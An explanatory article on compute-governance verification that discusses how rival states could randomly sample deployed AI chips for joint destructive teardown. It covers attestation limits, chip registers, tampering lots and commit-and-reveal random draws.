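# Random sampling of deployed AI chips for joint destructive inspection

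## Why rivals would take each other's AI chips apart

Random sampling of deployed AI chips for joint destructive inspection is a proposed way for rival states to check that the chips in each other's data centres match an agreed design. Inspectors would pick a few chips at random from working clusters. Technicians from both sides would then open them, strip them layer by layer, photograph the circuits and compare the photographs with the design. The proposal is part of a young field that studies how to verify limits on artificial intelligence and borrows heavily from nuclear arms control.

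An AI chip is a processor specialised for neural network arithmetic, and developers connect thousands of them to train a large model. States that agreed to limit such training would find it hard to check one another from outside. Shavit (2023) observed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that training a permitted model and training a forbidden one use the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. A satellite image may show the building but not what the machines inside compute. Several proposals therefore rely on evidence from the chips themselves, which is only as reliable as the chips.

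Here, the host is the party that owns and runs the chips. The inspector is the rival party that checks them, or an international body acting for that party. A tampered chip is one whose hardware differs from the agreed design in a way that could defeat verification, whether it was changed in the factory or afterwards. Teardown means the destructive examination of a chip.

### What a chip can attest

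Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity and the software it runs. The chip signs it with a private key, a secret number stored inside the chip that lets it produce digital signatures no other device can.

When the chip powers up, a feature called secure boot checks the signature on its firmware (the low-level software that controls the hardware) and lets the firmware run only if an approved authority, usually the vendor, has signed it. The chip then computes hashes of the code it has loaded, which are short strings that change if the code is altered at all. It signs these hashes together with a fresh random number from the inspector, so that the host can't replay an old response. The inspector checks the signature to learn which chip produced it, and compares the hashes with reference values to learn which firmware the chip runs.

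Once the inspector knows which firmware a chip is running, that firmware can supply evidence about the chip's work. In Shavit's design, it interrupts the chip at random moments, copies the portion of the neural network then in memory to the host's own storage, and keeps a hash of the copy. The timing is random because a host that knew the schedule could swap in innocent data just beforehand. The inspector sees only the hash, but can later require the host to account for the matching data. The two sides can then re-run parts of the declared training to check whether it produces that data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes a broader version in which chips sign certificates stating that a given model came from particular code and data. Firmware might also supply evidence of a chip's location.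 *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses chips that exchange timed signals with servers around the world, so that the delay shows roughly where each chip is.

All of this fails if someone extracts the private key. They can then have another device sign in place of the original chip, and the inspector will receive correct signatures from a machine that runs something else. Nvidia's H100 has such a key, though Scher and Thiergart considered it unclear how well Nvidia had secured it. Baker and colleagues also point out that in secure boot the firmware measures itself, so malicious firmware could in principle return the hash of the approved version. They propose stripping and scanning the part of the chip that stores the firmware, ideally only the small program that runs first.

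### The limits of attestation when the host holds the chip

Ordinary computer security tries to keep attackers away from the machine, but here the suspected attacker owns it, keeps it in its own building for years and may have the budget of a state. Shavit reports that hardware security specialists generally believe an attacker with unlimited physical access can undermine both attestation and the enforcement of signed firmware.

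The record of commercial products gives little reason to trust chip security features. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who used a laptop to break a highly certified Intel security module in 2020. They also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 across its own and AMD's comparable technologies. They add that some products have improved, and that iPhones in particular are now much harder to break into by publicly known methods. But those products faced hobbyists and academics. Hardware flaws are also mostly permanent. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, so an agreement reached soon would probably have to rely on chips whose security features neither side fully trusts.

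Shavit proposes trying to detect attacks afterwards rather than prevent every one. He argues that most attacks on hardware require physical damage to the chip, and that this damage would be nearly impossible to hide from a later inspection, especially if the chip's packaging showed any attempt to open it. A host that expects inspection then has a reason not to tamper. Baker and colleagues apply the same reasoning to secure boot. They require it to be at least tamper-evident, meaning that nobody can disable it without leaving traces. Unless it is also tamper-proof, inspectors must check randomly chosen chips for those traces. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a different design called "flexHEG", a separate security processor that sits beside the AI chip, with both inside a protective enclosure. They do not expect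 the enclosure, at least at first, to withstand an owner with unrestricted access, so they also call for random inspection.

Shavit's claim is about most attacks, and he argues for it from hardware security in general, without a trial on AI chips. An attacker who extracts the key through a software flaw doesn't need to cut into the chip. Inspection after the fact therefore addresses only physical attacks, and other defences are needed against software attacks.

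### Tampering in the rack and backdoors from the factory

The worry so far has been that the host receives sound chips, opens some of them, extracts keys or rewires the circuits that check signatures, and puts the chips back into use in its own racks. Only the inspector has reason to worry about this, since the host knows what its own staff have done.

A backdoor is a hidden function that the designer or manufacturer builds into a chip before it is deployed. Who has reason to fear one depends on who made the chip. If the host's own industry made it, the inspector may suspect that it left the factory able to switch off its logging. Shavit mentions this kind of collusion between chipmaker and host. If a company from the inspector's country made it, the host has more reason to worry, because the chip might leak the host's secrets or stop working on a foreign command.

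China's dispute with Nvidia over the H20 is a real example of the host's fear. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over concerns that the chips could be tracked and turned off remotely. It demanded an explanation of "backdoor safety risks" and supporting documents, according to Fortune (2025). About two weeks earlier, the Trump administration had allowed Nvidia to resume H20 sales to China. The regulator's statement, quoted by TRT World (2025), cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was already mature. An Nvidia spokesperson said its chips have no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them", according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor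 safety risks in H20 chips*. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) explains that such a summons is typically not a penalty under Chinese law. The episode does not establish whether a backdoor exists, but it shows that a government will treat foreign-designed AI chips as a possible security threat, and that the vendor's word may not be enough to reassure it.

An agreement might require functions close to those that alarmed the Chinese regulator. Using timed signals to locate a chip is a form of tracking. Some proposals also include a form of remote shutdown, operating licences, under which a chip stops working properly unless an authority renews its permission. Aarne and Petrie warn that if one bloc designed the security processor for another bloc's chips, deliberate flaws in the licence mechanism might let the first bloc restrict those chips in unexpected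 ways. A host that accepts such functions has more reason to find out exactly what is in the silicon.

A host with imported chips might want joint teardown for its own protection, not only as a concession to the inspector. It could buy a few chips and take them apart alone, but a joint examination would also give it the declared design to compare them with, and a result that the other side has watched and will find harder to dismiss as invented. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest that a host could scan all the monitoring devices an inspector might install in a data centre, and tear down a random sample, to make sure that they contain no equipment for spying or sabotage.

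A teardown shows whether a chip matches the agreed design, so it will not reveal a backdoor that is part of that design. Baker and colleagues therefore treat verifying the design as a separate task, and note that hardware security research more often assumes an untrustworthy manufacturer than an untrustworthy designer. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the American National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They recommend an international review in which the designers justify every choice, or a new design that the parties draw up together. Another option they give is to run everything through two security processors, one from each bloc, and lock the device if the outputs differ. Each side would then have less need to trust either processor, at extra cost, but both would still have to trust the enclosure around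 them.

### Why the examination destroys the chip

An inspector can read a serial number or look for a broken seal without damaging the chip, but finding a few altered transistors is much harder. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, with features measured in nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), and the wiring in the upper layers covers the layers below.

The established method is delayering. Technicians remove one layer of the chip, scan the exposed surface with an electron microscope, and repeat until they reach the bottom. The images show the layout, the physical arrangement of wires and transistors, which the technicians compare with the layout the designer declared. They then work back from the layout to the netlist, a list of every component and its connections, and check that against the claimed design. This second step is called circuit extraction. Baker and colleagues note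 that chip companies already do this to find the causes of failures and to gather evidence in intellectual-property cases. Its use between hostile states would be new, and Baker and colleagues list automatically matching a scanned layout to a design as an unsolved research problem.

Delayering destroys a chip, so the parties can examine only a sample and must infer the condition of the rest. This works well when cheating takes many chips, as a large training run does. Shavit gives a formula for how many chips an inspector must sample to catch such a run. Sampling is weaker against a host that needs only a handful of chips to cheat.

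### From checking serial numbers to stripping layers

The idea of sampling chips is older than the idea of tearing them down. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) sketched "tampering detection inspections" in an appendix. States would give every advanced AI chip a unique identifier and declare its location. Inspectors would pick a random sample by identifier, often at short notice, and check those chips for tampering after the data centre's operators gave them access. Video cameras would watch for tampering between visits. Baker did not specify teardown, and he meant the scheme to show that methods with precedents in nuclear arms control could work, "not a policy suggestion".

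Shavit's paper appeared at about the same time, and the two papers cite each other. His inspector confirms the serial number, reads the chip's logs and checks that nobody has physically interfered with the logging mechanism. The inspection could happen in the data centre or, if the host would rather keep foreigners out, at a neutral site, after the host has removed storage drives and other sensitive parts. He doesn't propose taking the chip apart either. He estimates that one inspector could verify at least 1,000 chips a year, or about four every working day, which is plausible for a check that leaves the chip intact but hardly for one that takes it apart layer by layer.

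Later reports moved towards comparing the silicon with its design. In a report dated November 2024 and released as a preprint in June 2025, Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) recommend that international inspectors evaluate chip designs and confirm that a small number of randomly selected fabricated chips implement the intended design. The check is meant to detect backdoors inserted at the factory, but they do not name teardown as the method. For chips already in data centres, they list a separate check for modifications, which they expect to be easy if the chips are tamper-evident to begin with.

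In April 2025, Aarne and Petrie went further for new devices. They proposed testing a small random sample of finished units extensively and imaging some of those chips "in great detail" to confirm that they match the design. Once a device is in use, they proposed only random on-site inspection to check that the registered owner still has it and that it shows no signs of tampering.

The RAND paper of July 2025 is the only one of these proposals that plainly calls for teardown. Baker and colleagues list delayering, scanning and circuit verification of a random sample as a way to secure the hardware, alone or together with oversight of manufacturing. They class these steps as technically ambitious and discuss how to make delayering fast enough to be useful. The paper had not gone through formal peer review. Drawing chips from working racks, as Baker and Shavit proposed in 2023, and then destructively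 examining them in full in front of both parties combines elements that these authors mostly treated separately.

MIRI's later draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), relies more on access than on laboratory work. It would initially give inspectors ongoing physical access to chips in monitored facilities while the parties developed tamper-resistant mechanisms. Scher and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist. No joint teardown of AI chips by rival governments is publicly known.

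## The list of chips and how tampering clusters in it

Inspectors must draw a random sample from a list of chips, and the result applies only to chips on that list. Suppose a host registers 100,000 chips and keeps another 5,000 in an undeclared building. They could tear down all 100,000 registered chips, find no tampering, and still know nothing about the other 5,000. An agreement therefore needs both a chip register (an agreed list of chips by unique identifier and location) and a way to find chips missing from it.

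### Finding chips that are not on the register

Many chips may be missing from the list when an agreement begins. Shavit wrote in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and that governments might be unable to locate some of them. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), newer training methods can combine different kinds of hardware, so a developer could add older, unregistered chips to a registered cluster and exceed a training limit without the regulator noticing.

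One way to check the list is to compare it with the number of chips ever made. Shavit reports that in 2023 fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips at 14 nanometres or below, the range used for efficient AI training, so monitors could count their output. For chips already sold, Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on chipmakers' records and existing government registries. They expect high coverage because a few multinational companies hold most of the chips, but they warn that governments may be able to make companies falsify records. Outside estimates of chip sales by type, such as the research organisation Epoch AI's, would give a rough independent total.

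If the register falls well short of the total, the inspector learns that chips are missing but not where they are. Scher and colleagues propose looking for them using intelligence work, power consumption data, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which are visits to sites that one party suspects. Their draft treaty would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities, so hiding a larger cluster would be a violation regardless of what the chips were used for.

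### What the register records and who supplies it

Scher and Thiergart describe a register of each chip's owner and location, updated at every sale, and judge that states could set one up in less than a year. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds the chip's serial number, ownership history and declared use to such a register. An inspector who wants to sample for tampering also needs to know which chips were made together and which were handled together.

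That information comes from several companies. A foundry prints the circuits on silicon discs called wafers. A packaging company cuts the wafers into pieces called dies and mounts them in finished chips. The vendor, such as Nvidia, sells the chips, and an operator runs them in a data centre. A register built for sampling would need roughly the following entries.

| Entry | Who has the data | How the other side could check it |
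|---|---|---|
| Chip identifier | Vendor | Read it electronically from the chip and compare it with the vendor's list |
| Wafer batch and packaging batch | Foundry and packaging company | Compare the number of dies sent, received and packaged |
| Shipment | Vendor and server maker | Compare with export and customs records |
| Server and position in the rack | Server maker and operator | Check a few servers on site |
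| Owner and site | Seller and operator | Compare both parties' sales records and visit the site |
| Date and reason for each move or repair | Operator and repair company | Compare with camera footage and the times when the chip was switched off |

Shavit proposes a chain of custody in which wafers and dies move securely from one company to the next, and whoever last held a missing item is responsible for it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests random audits of the companies involved, from foundries to data centres. Comparing these companies' records is most useful when the companies answer to different governments. If a vendor in the inspector's country sold the chips, the inspector can check the host's records against the vendor's. If the host's industry made the chips, every record may come from companies under the host's influence, and the inspector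 would need cameras or staff in the factories.

A smuggling case shows why the register can't rely on labels. In March 2026 the United States charged three people with conspiring to divert AI servers to China (Department of Justice, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*). The defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of empty server shells to fool inspectors. Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro employees accused of smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware* (2026) describes camera images of workers using hair dryers to move serial-number stickers from real servers to the shells. An inspector who checked only the stickers would have found nothing missing. Shavit notes that manufacturers often burn a serial number into the chip itself, where an inspector can read it electronically. An empty shell would fail that test, but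 a device built to imitate the chip might pass.

### The flexHEG registry and the industry's own tracking

Aarne and Petrie describe a broader registry to accompany their flexHEG security processors. A table in their report lists five kinds of item, each with a random on-site check:

- For a flexHEG device, inspectors check ownership and look for tampering.
- For an AI chip without flexHEG, they confirm the owner and check that the chip is not part of a powerful unregistered cluster.
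- At a data centre, they look for unregistered clusters.
- At a chip factory, they check that no production line is making unregistered AI chips.
- For chipmaking equipment, they confirm that it is on its registered production line.

The visits to data centres and factories help with chips missing from the list because they start from a place rather than a list entry. Aarne and Petrie think a system could work without a registry only if its devices were perfectly tamper-proof and could always block violations, and if nobody worried about chips outside the system. They consider this very unlikely when states first come to rely on flexHEG.

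Chip companies want better tracking for commercial reasons, mainly to keep out counterfeit and altered parts. In January 2026, NIST, the American standards institute, brought together chipmakers, cloud companies, carmakers and government agencies at its *Semiconductor Traceability and Provenance Workshop*. According to *Chip Traceability Viewpoint* (Andersen, Eilertson and colleagues, 2026), Google and Microsoft told the workshop that cloud providers must verify that their hardware is authentic and cannot do it alone.

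The companies have not yet built a shared system. Lightman, Amberiadis and Rekhi (2026), in *Semiconductor Supply Chain & Traceability Effort at NIST*, report that few participants wanted to replace their internal systems with a universal one, and that many were reluctant to expose proprietary data. One working group's goal for the following year was only to agree on a minimum set of data to record. In May 2026 NIST planned to start on a prototype within a couple of months and probably hold a workshop about it in spring 2027. A treaty could borrow the resulting data format, but it would need stronger checks, because a cheating host, unlike a cloud company that buys chips, does not want its own records to be true.

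### Grouping chips by production and by handling

A lot is a group of chips that share a production or handling history, so if one has been tampered with, the others are more likely to have been tampered with too. Each chip belongs to several lots. Chips from one wafer batch went through the foundry together, so a secret change to the circuit pattern would affect them all. Chips from one packaging batch passed along the same assembly line, where someone could add a component. Chips in one shipment also form a lot, because someone could intercept them together on the way.

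After installation, chips in the same server form one lot because whoever opens the server can reach all of them. Chips at the same site are exposed to the same staff, and chips with a shared repair history have passed through the same workshop. Operators already have a reason to record repairs. According to the *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), machines that have failed once are more likely to fail again even after repair, and the developers exclude them from large training runs. A single chip can also belong to several production lots. Lightman and colleagues note that manufacturers increasingly combine dies from several vendors in one package, so a chip's entry may need to list several wafer batches.

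Suppose a register lists 100,000 chips from 100 production batches of 1,000, and each batch is spread evenly across 20 sites that hold 5,000 chips each. A saboteur at the foundry alters every chip in batch 37. Each site then receives about 50 altered chips, or 1% of its stock, so no site looks worse than another. If the chips are grouped by production batch instead, one group is entirely tampered and the other 99 are clean.

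Now suppose that the foundry was honest, but technicians at site 12 switched off 250 chips during a week of maintenance in March and altered 200 of them. The altered chips came from all 100 batches, about two from each, so sorting by batch does not group them together. Sorting by site and shutdown date puts all 200 in a group of 250.

The same register therefore has to support both groupings, so that the inspector can, for example, draw at least one chip from every lot of either kind. Aarne and Petrie suggest giving each customer as random a mix of devices as possible, so that nobody could predictably buy up a compromised batch. This would also scatter such a batch across sites, which makes the production records more important. They also suggest having flexHEG devices log when they are switched on and off, and requiring the owner to explain the gaps. Those logs would help the inspector group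 chips by date of handling, provided that the host could not alter them.

### How chips leave the register

Chips leave service when they fail, are sent for repair or change owners. Published reliability figures mostly count interruptions to training, not chips removed, so any estimate of how many chips leave service each year is indirect.

Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs, the most common type of AI chip. Faults in the GPU or its memory caused about 32% of them. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 servers, assuming eight per server, would have about 10,500 interruptions a year, some 3,300 of them from GPU faults. The paper gives a much higher rate for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, one failure every 18 minutes, or about 29,000 a year.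 If the share from GPU faults stays the same, they would cause about 9,200 of those failures. That is close to an older estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, which extrapolated from 54 days of Meta's Llama 3 training on 16,384 H100s to an annual failure rate of about 9%, or 9,000 chips in 100,000.

If every such fault removed one chip, about 3,000 to 9,000 of 100,000 chips would leave in a year. The real number may be lower, because many faults do not disable the hardware. *Leto* (2026) reports that restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance. The number may also be higher. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites an IBM report that 2–5% of hardware fails per month and that many failures need repair by the vendor, but that rate may cover servers and other parts as well as chips.

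Many more chips move than fail. Meta's software removes a whole faulty server, so seven working chips may leave the rack along with the broken one. Operators also need spares, and *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) projects that large systems would need 5–20% extra capacity to cope with GPU failures. The register should include the spares, since an unused chip in a storeroom is easy to alter unnoticed. Operators also retire working chips. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a data centre with limited power may replace them because newer ones do more computation per watt.

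All this movement gives a host a way to hide evidence. It could report 50 tampered chips as broken and discard them before the next draw, and 50 extra failures would hardly stand out among several thousand. Failures concentrated in one place wouldn't prove much either, because ordinary failures can cluster too. *SSH-Net* (2026) reports that on the older Titan supercomputer, GPUs at the top of a cabinet tended to fail sooner than those at the bottom.

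Aarne and Petrie propose verifiable disposal, in which the owner sends failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. In a teardown scheme, the facility could hold each chip until the next draw before destroying it, so that the host could not keep it out of the draw by calling it broken. The chip's register entry would close only after inspectors had confirmed its identifier and watched its destruction. A chip sent for repair would stay on the register with a record of who had it and when, and any replacement would get its own entry. The seller and the buyer could both report a resale. Shavit adds that if a host lost many chips, or destroyed them beyond recognition, the inspecting body could investigate whether the host was lying.

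### The register as a military secret

A complete register would show a rival how many AI chips the host has, how new they are and where they are. A military planner could use it to estimate the host's computing power and choose targets, and a competitor could work out how large a model a company can train. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification under their agreement could leak sensitive information. A host might also own chips that it obtained in violation of the other side's export controls, and listing them would reveal the violation.

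The host could reveal less by committing to the list and opening only the entries that the inspector draws. A commitment is a cryptographic value that hides an entry but prevents the host from changing it later. Shavit's hashed training records work similarly, and the host would open them inside a computer cluster that both sides trust.

The commitments hide only part of the information in the list. Unless the host adds dummy entries, the inspector can learn the number of chips by counting the commitments. The opened entries are also a random sample of the whole stock, so 300 of them would usually be enough to estimate each site's share of the chips to within about six percentage points. To sample from each lot separately, the inspector must also know which entries belong together, although the host could replace the names of batches and sites with arbitrary labels.

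A commitment also does not prove that the list is complete, because the host can leave chips out before it commits. The inspector could test for this by picking a chip in a data centre or from a vendor's sales records and asking the host to open that chip's entry. If the host cannot show an entry that it committed to before the request, the chip was not on the list.

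## Choosing the chips so that neither side can steer the draw

Once the two sides have agreed on a register, someone has to choose which of its chips to inspect. If the host chose, a dishonest host would hand over clean chips, and the inspector would have no reason to believe the result even if the host were honest.

An inspector who chooses the chips is more likely to catch a cheat, because the host doesn't know in advance which chips have to be clean. In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues reviewed a proposed scheme for checking nuclear warheads and considered this one of its more important features. They call it "delayed choice" because the inspector decides which items to test only after the host has prepared several.

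An inspector who could freely choose which AI chips to examine could also use that choice to spy. A teardown maps a chip's circuits, so an inspector from a country with a weaker chip industry might keep asking for the host's newest model. The inspector might also pick chips from a military cluster, or take so many from one cluster that a training run has to stop. It could also have an agent alter a chip during shipping, then pick that chip and accuse the host of tampering.

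A third party has less to gain from the host's designs, but either side might bribe or pressure its staff. A random draw keeps anyone from targeting particular chips. If an agent planted one altered chip among 100,000 and the parties drew 300 at random, they would have only a 0.3% chance of drawing it. The host must also give up any right to refuse a drawn chip, since it could use that right to keep tampered chips from being inspected.

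### Rival inspectors or a neutral body

A random draw still needs people to run it, collect the chips and report what they find. In treaties between two states, the parties have nearly always done this kind of work themselves. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. In multilateral treaties an institution supplied the inspectors 47.4% of the time. These figures describe what states agreed to and don't measure which arrangement works better. A treaty with two members also has less need of an international body.

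The case for bilateral inspection is that a rival has a strong motive to find cheating. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper, add that most treaties are reciprocal, so a host that obstructs an inspection knows it may get the same treatment when it soon becomes the inspector. But they assume that both sides want the agreement to succeed. Reciprocity might restrain a host that is tempted to obstruct, but it does little to stop one that has already decided to cheat.

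Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new inspection organisation for a treaty with many members. Hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to coordinate, and a government would find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political. Another reason to involve outsiders, according to Marleau and colleagues, is that other states may want proof that the two rivals are not colluding to fake the results. A country that has limited its own AI development because the two largest powers promised to limit theirs would want such proof.

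Hiring inspectors could be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. This pay gap matters less for the draw than for technical work, because anyone who can follow a published procedure could run the draw. The two states could therefore make the draw themselves while a neutral body witnesses it and keeps the records. Whoever employs the inspectors, the host's staff can accompany them throughout the visit. Baker and colleagues note that this is long-standing practice in nuclear arms control.

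### The Los Alamos method

Nuclear inspectors have a related problem with the machines that measure warheads. The host won't let the inspector examine a machine that has measured a secret object, and the inspector doesn't trust a machine that the host has controlled. Each side wants to be the last to check it in private. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, proposed a way around this in 2010:

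1. The host presents several supposedly identical copies of the machine, or of one of its parts.
2. The inspector picks one copy at random to measure the warhead.
3. The inspector picks at least one other copy at random to examine later in its own laboratory.
4. If the copies are identical, what the inspector learns about the laboratory copy is also true of the one that measured the warhead.

The 2012 version adds steps before and after the selection. Both sides design the machine together, and the host checks several copies to make sure they will not leak secrets. The inspector then draws one for use and one or more for its laboratory, and the parties store the rest under joint seal as spares. They test the selected machine together on site before using it. The host has approved every copy before the draw, so it can accept whichever one the inspector picks.

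Suppose the host has altered two of the five copies it presents. The inspector has a 40% chance of taking an altered copy to its laboratory, where it may find the alteration. The cheating succeeds only if the inspector draws an altered copy for use and a clean one for the laboratory, which happens 30% of the time (2/5 × 3/4).

MacArthur and colleagues warn that selection "by itself is not an authentication technique". It moves the examination to where the inspector has more time and better equipment, but someone still has to examine the copy and be able to recognise an alteration. The inspector also needs continuity of knowledge, which is unbroken evidence that neither copy has changed since the draw. In 2012 MacArthur and colleagues added that the practical side of random selection was "not well understood".

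Similarity also doesn't prove that the copies are genuine. Marleau and colleagues point out that a host's declared warheads could all match each other and still be no different from an empty container. Likewise, if a factory put the same backdoor into every chip, the chips would all look alike, and inspectors would have to compare them with the agreed design to find the backdoor.

### What changes when the chips are already in use

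In the Los Alamos method, random selection determines which copy goes into use, so an altered copy may end up in storage and do no harm. Chips on a register, by contrast, are already running in places the host chose. The host could put tampered chips where it needs them, and they would keep working there unless the inspector drew them.

The chips are also no longer new, and their histories differ, so the parties need a large enough sample, spread across the different lots, to draw conclusions about the chips they don't inspect.

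Deployed chips have processed the host's secrets, whereas the Los Alamos laboratory copy never measured a warhead. So the host will want to clear a drawn chip's memory before releasing it, which gives its staff a reason to handle the chip after they know it has been chosen.

Finally, the Los Alamos inspector draws once before each measurement, but a host could alter its chips the day after a draw. The parties would have to repeat the draw for as long as the agreement lasts, preferably at times the host can't predict.

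### A joint draw with ten chips

Computer scientists have a standard method, called commit-and-reveal, that lets people who distrust each other produce a random number together. Suppose a register lists ten chips, numbered 0 to 9, and the parties have agreed to tear down two. The host has tampered with chip 7.

1. The parties settle any disputes about the register, and the host publishes a hash of the numbered list so that it can't change the list later.
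2. Each side secretly chooses a random four-digit number and publishes a commitment to it. The host chooses 4817 and the inspector chooses 2596.
3. Both sides reveal their numbers and check them against the commitments.
4. They add the numbers and keep the last four digits, which gives 7413. This is the seed, the number from which they will derive the selection.
5. A rule that they agreed beforehand turns the seed into chip numbers. Here they read the digits from left to right and skip repeats, so they draw chips 7 and 4. (If all four digits were the same, they would start again.)

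The seed is random as long as one side chose its number at random and the other side had to commit without knowing it. Without commitments, the host could wait until the inspector announced 2596 and then claim to have chosen 0304. The seed would be 2900, and the draw would pick chips 2 and 9.

A real draw needs much longer numbers. With only 10,000 possibilities, the inspector could compute the hash of every number and find the one the host had committed to. Random strings of 256 bits would make this impossible in practice. Instead of adding the strings, the parties could join them end to end and hash the result. *Commit-Reveal²* (Lee and Gee, 2025) uses this method in a design for blockchains (shared public records that many computers maintain together). To pick chips from a long numbered register, a program can hash the seed together with 1, then 2, then 3, and so on, and convert each result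 into a position in the register. Anyone with the seed and the register can repeat the calculation.

The parties must also reject any commitment identical to the other side's. Some systems combine the two sides' strings with an operation called XOR, which produces only zeros when the strings are identical. In such a system, a side could copy its rival's commitment, wait for the rival to reveal its string and then reveal the same string, knowing in advance that the seed would be all zeros.

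### Why the register comes before the seed

If the host already knew that the seed was 7413 when it numbered the chips, it would give its tampered chip a number other than 7 or 4. On a long register, it could do this without arousing suspicion by sorting the list by site, delivery date or serial number and checking which chips each order would select. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 chips are tampered and the parties draw 300. With a random ordering, the draw has about a 5% chance of missing every tampered chip, so the host would need about 20 attempts on average, which a computer could make in seconds.

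Other organisations already follow the safer order. Under the Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024), counties upload a hashed list of their ballot batches on the tenth day after an election, and officials create the seed on the thirteenth. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, uses a similar procedure to choose committee members from a pool of volunteers. *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2004) describes how the organisers publish the list early enough to settle disputes about who belongs on it. They also publish the exact algorithm and the future sources of randomness. Eastlake's 2023 draft revision adds a deadline for joining the pool.

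Removing a wrongly listed volunteer does little damage, but a host might exploit a similar allowance for chips. If the parties moved on to the next number whenever they couldn't find a drawn chip, the host could lose its tampered chips on purpose. A missing chip should therefore count against the host unless the host can document what happened to it.

### When one side refuses to reveal

Commit-and-reveal has a weakness known as the last-revealer attack. Suppose the inspector reveals 2596 first. The host adds its own number in private, sees that the draw will pick chip 7 and reports a computer failure. The inspector has only the host's commitment and can't work out the host's number from it. If the parties then start again with new numbers, the host has a second chance to keep chip 7 out of the draw.

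*Economic Security of VDF-Based Randomness Beacons* (2026) describes the same tactic in systems where one party computes the result. That party can discard results and force new runs until it gets one it likes. In the ten-chip example, one free restart cuts the chance of drawing chip 7 from 20% to 4%. If a larger draw would catch the host 95% of the time, one restart reduces this to about 90% and ten reduce it to about 57%. An inspector could also use restarts, for example to draw a chip model it wanted to study.

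One remedy is to penalize refusal. Lee and Gee require each participant to pay a deposit, but a state might willingly forfeit any realistic sum to protect a secret AI project. An agreement could instead treat a refusal as a failed inspection. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear non-proliferation practice already allows non-cooperation to count as a sign of a violation, and that an agreement could also make it a violation in itself. To guard against real computer failures, each side could leave a sealed copy of its string with a neutral body. Threshold schemes, which Lee and Gee also discuss, can split a string among several holders so that a set number of them can recover it together but no single holder can read it early.

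Lee and Gee's own remedy is to randomise the order in which participants reveal their strings. Each participant hashes its string twice and publishes the second hash. Everyone then reveals the first hash, and these hashes together determine who must reveal their string first, so no participant can plan to be last. This helps most with many participants, because with only two, each would still be last about half the time. Lee and Gee leave formal proofs of security to future work.

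The parties can also use a verifiable delay function to ensure that nobody knows the outcome when deciding whether to reveal. This is a calculation that takes a long time even on a fast computer but whose result others can check quickly. If the calculation takes a day and both sides must reveal within an hour, the host has to decide before it can know which chips the draw will pick. A state with unusually fast hardware might finish early, so the parties would need to allow a wide margin. *Economic Security of VDF-Based Randomness Beacons* also discusses this risk.

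Ferreira et al. (2026), in *Verifiable Randomness for Blockchain-Based Lottery Systems*, instead combine the players' secrets with a future public value, the hash of a blockchain block that does not yet exist. A player who reveals before the block appears can't know who will win. But they warn that the miners who produce Bitcoin blocks can bias the hashes, so this remedy depends on how hard the source of the public value is to bias.

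### Random numbers from beacons and dice

A randomness beacon regularly publishes random numbers for anyone to use. Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues built one that divides the work among three parties (*Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage*, 2024). NIST measures pairs of entangled photons, which gives results nobody can predict, and posts a hash of the data. The University of Colorado commits to its method of analysis before NIST takes the data. It then waits for a number from drand, an independent beacon, and uses that number to turn the data into 512 random bits. The parties record each step in linked chains of hashes, so none of them can secretly rewrite its own records. In the first 40 days, the system produced a number in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts.

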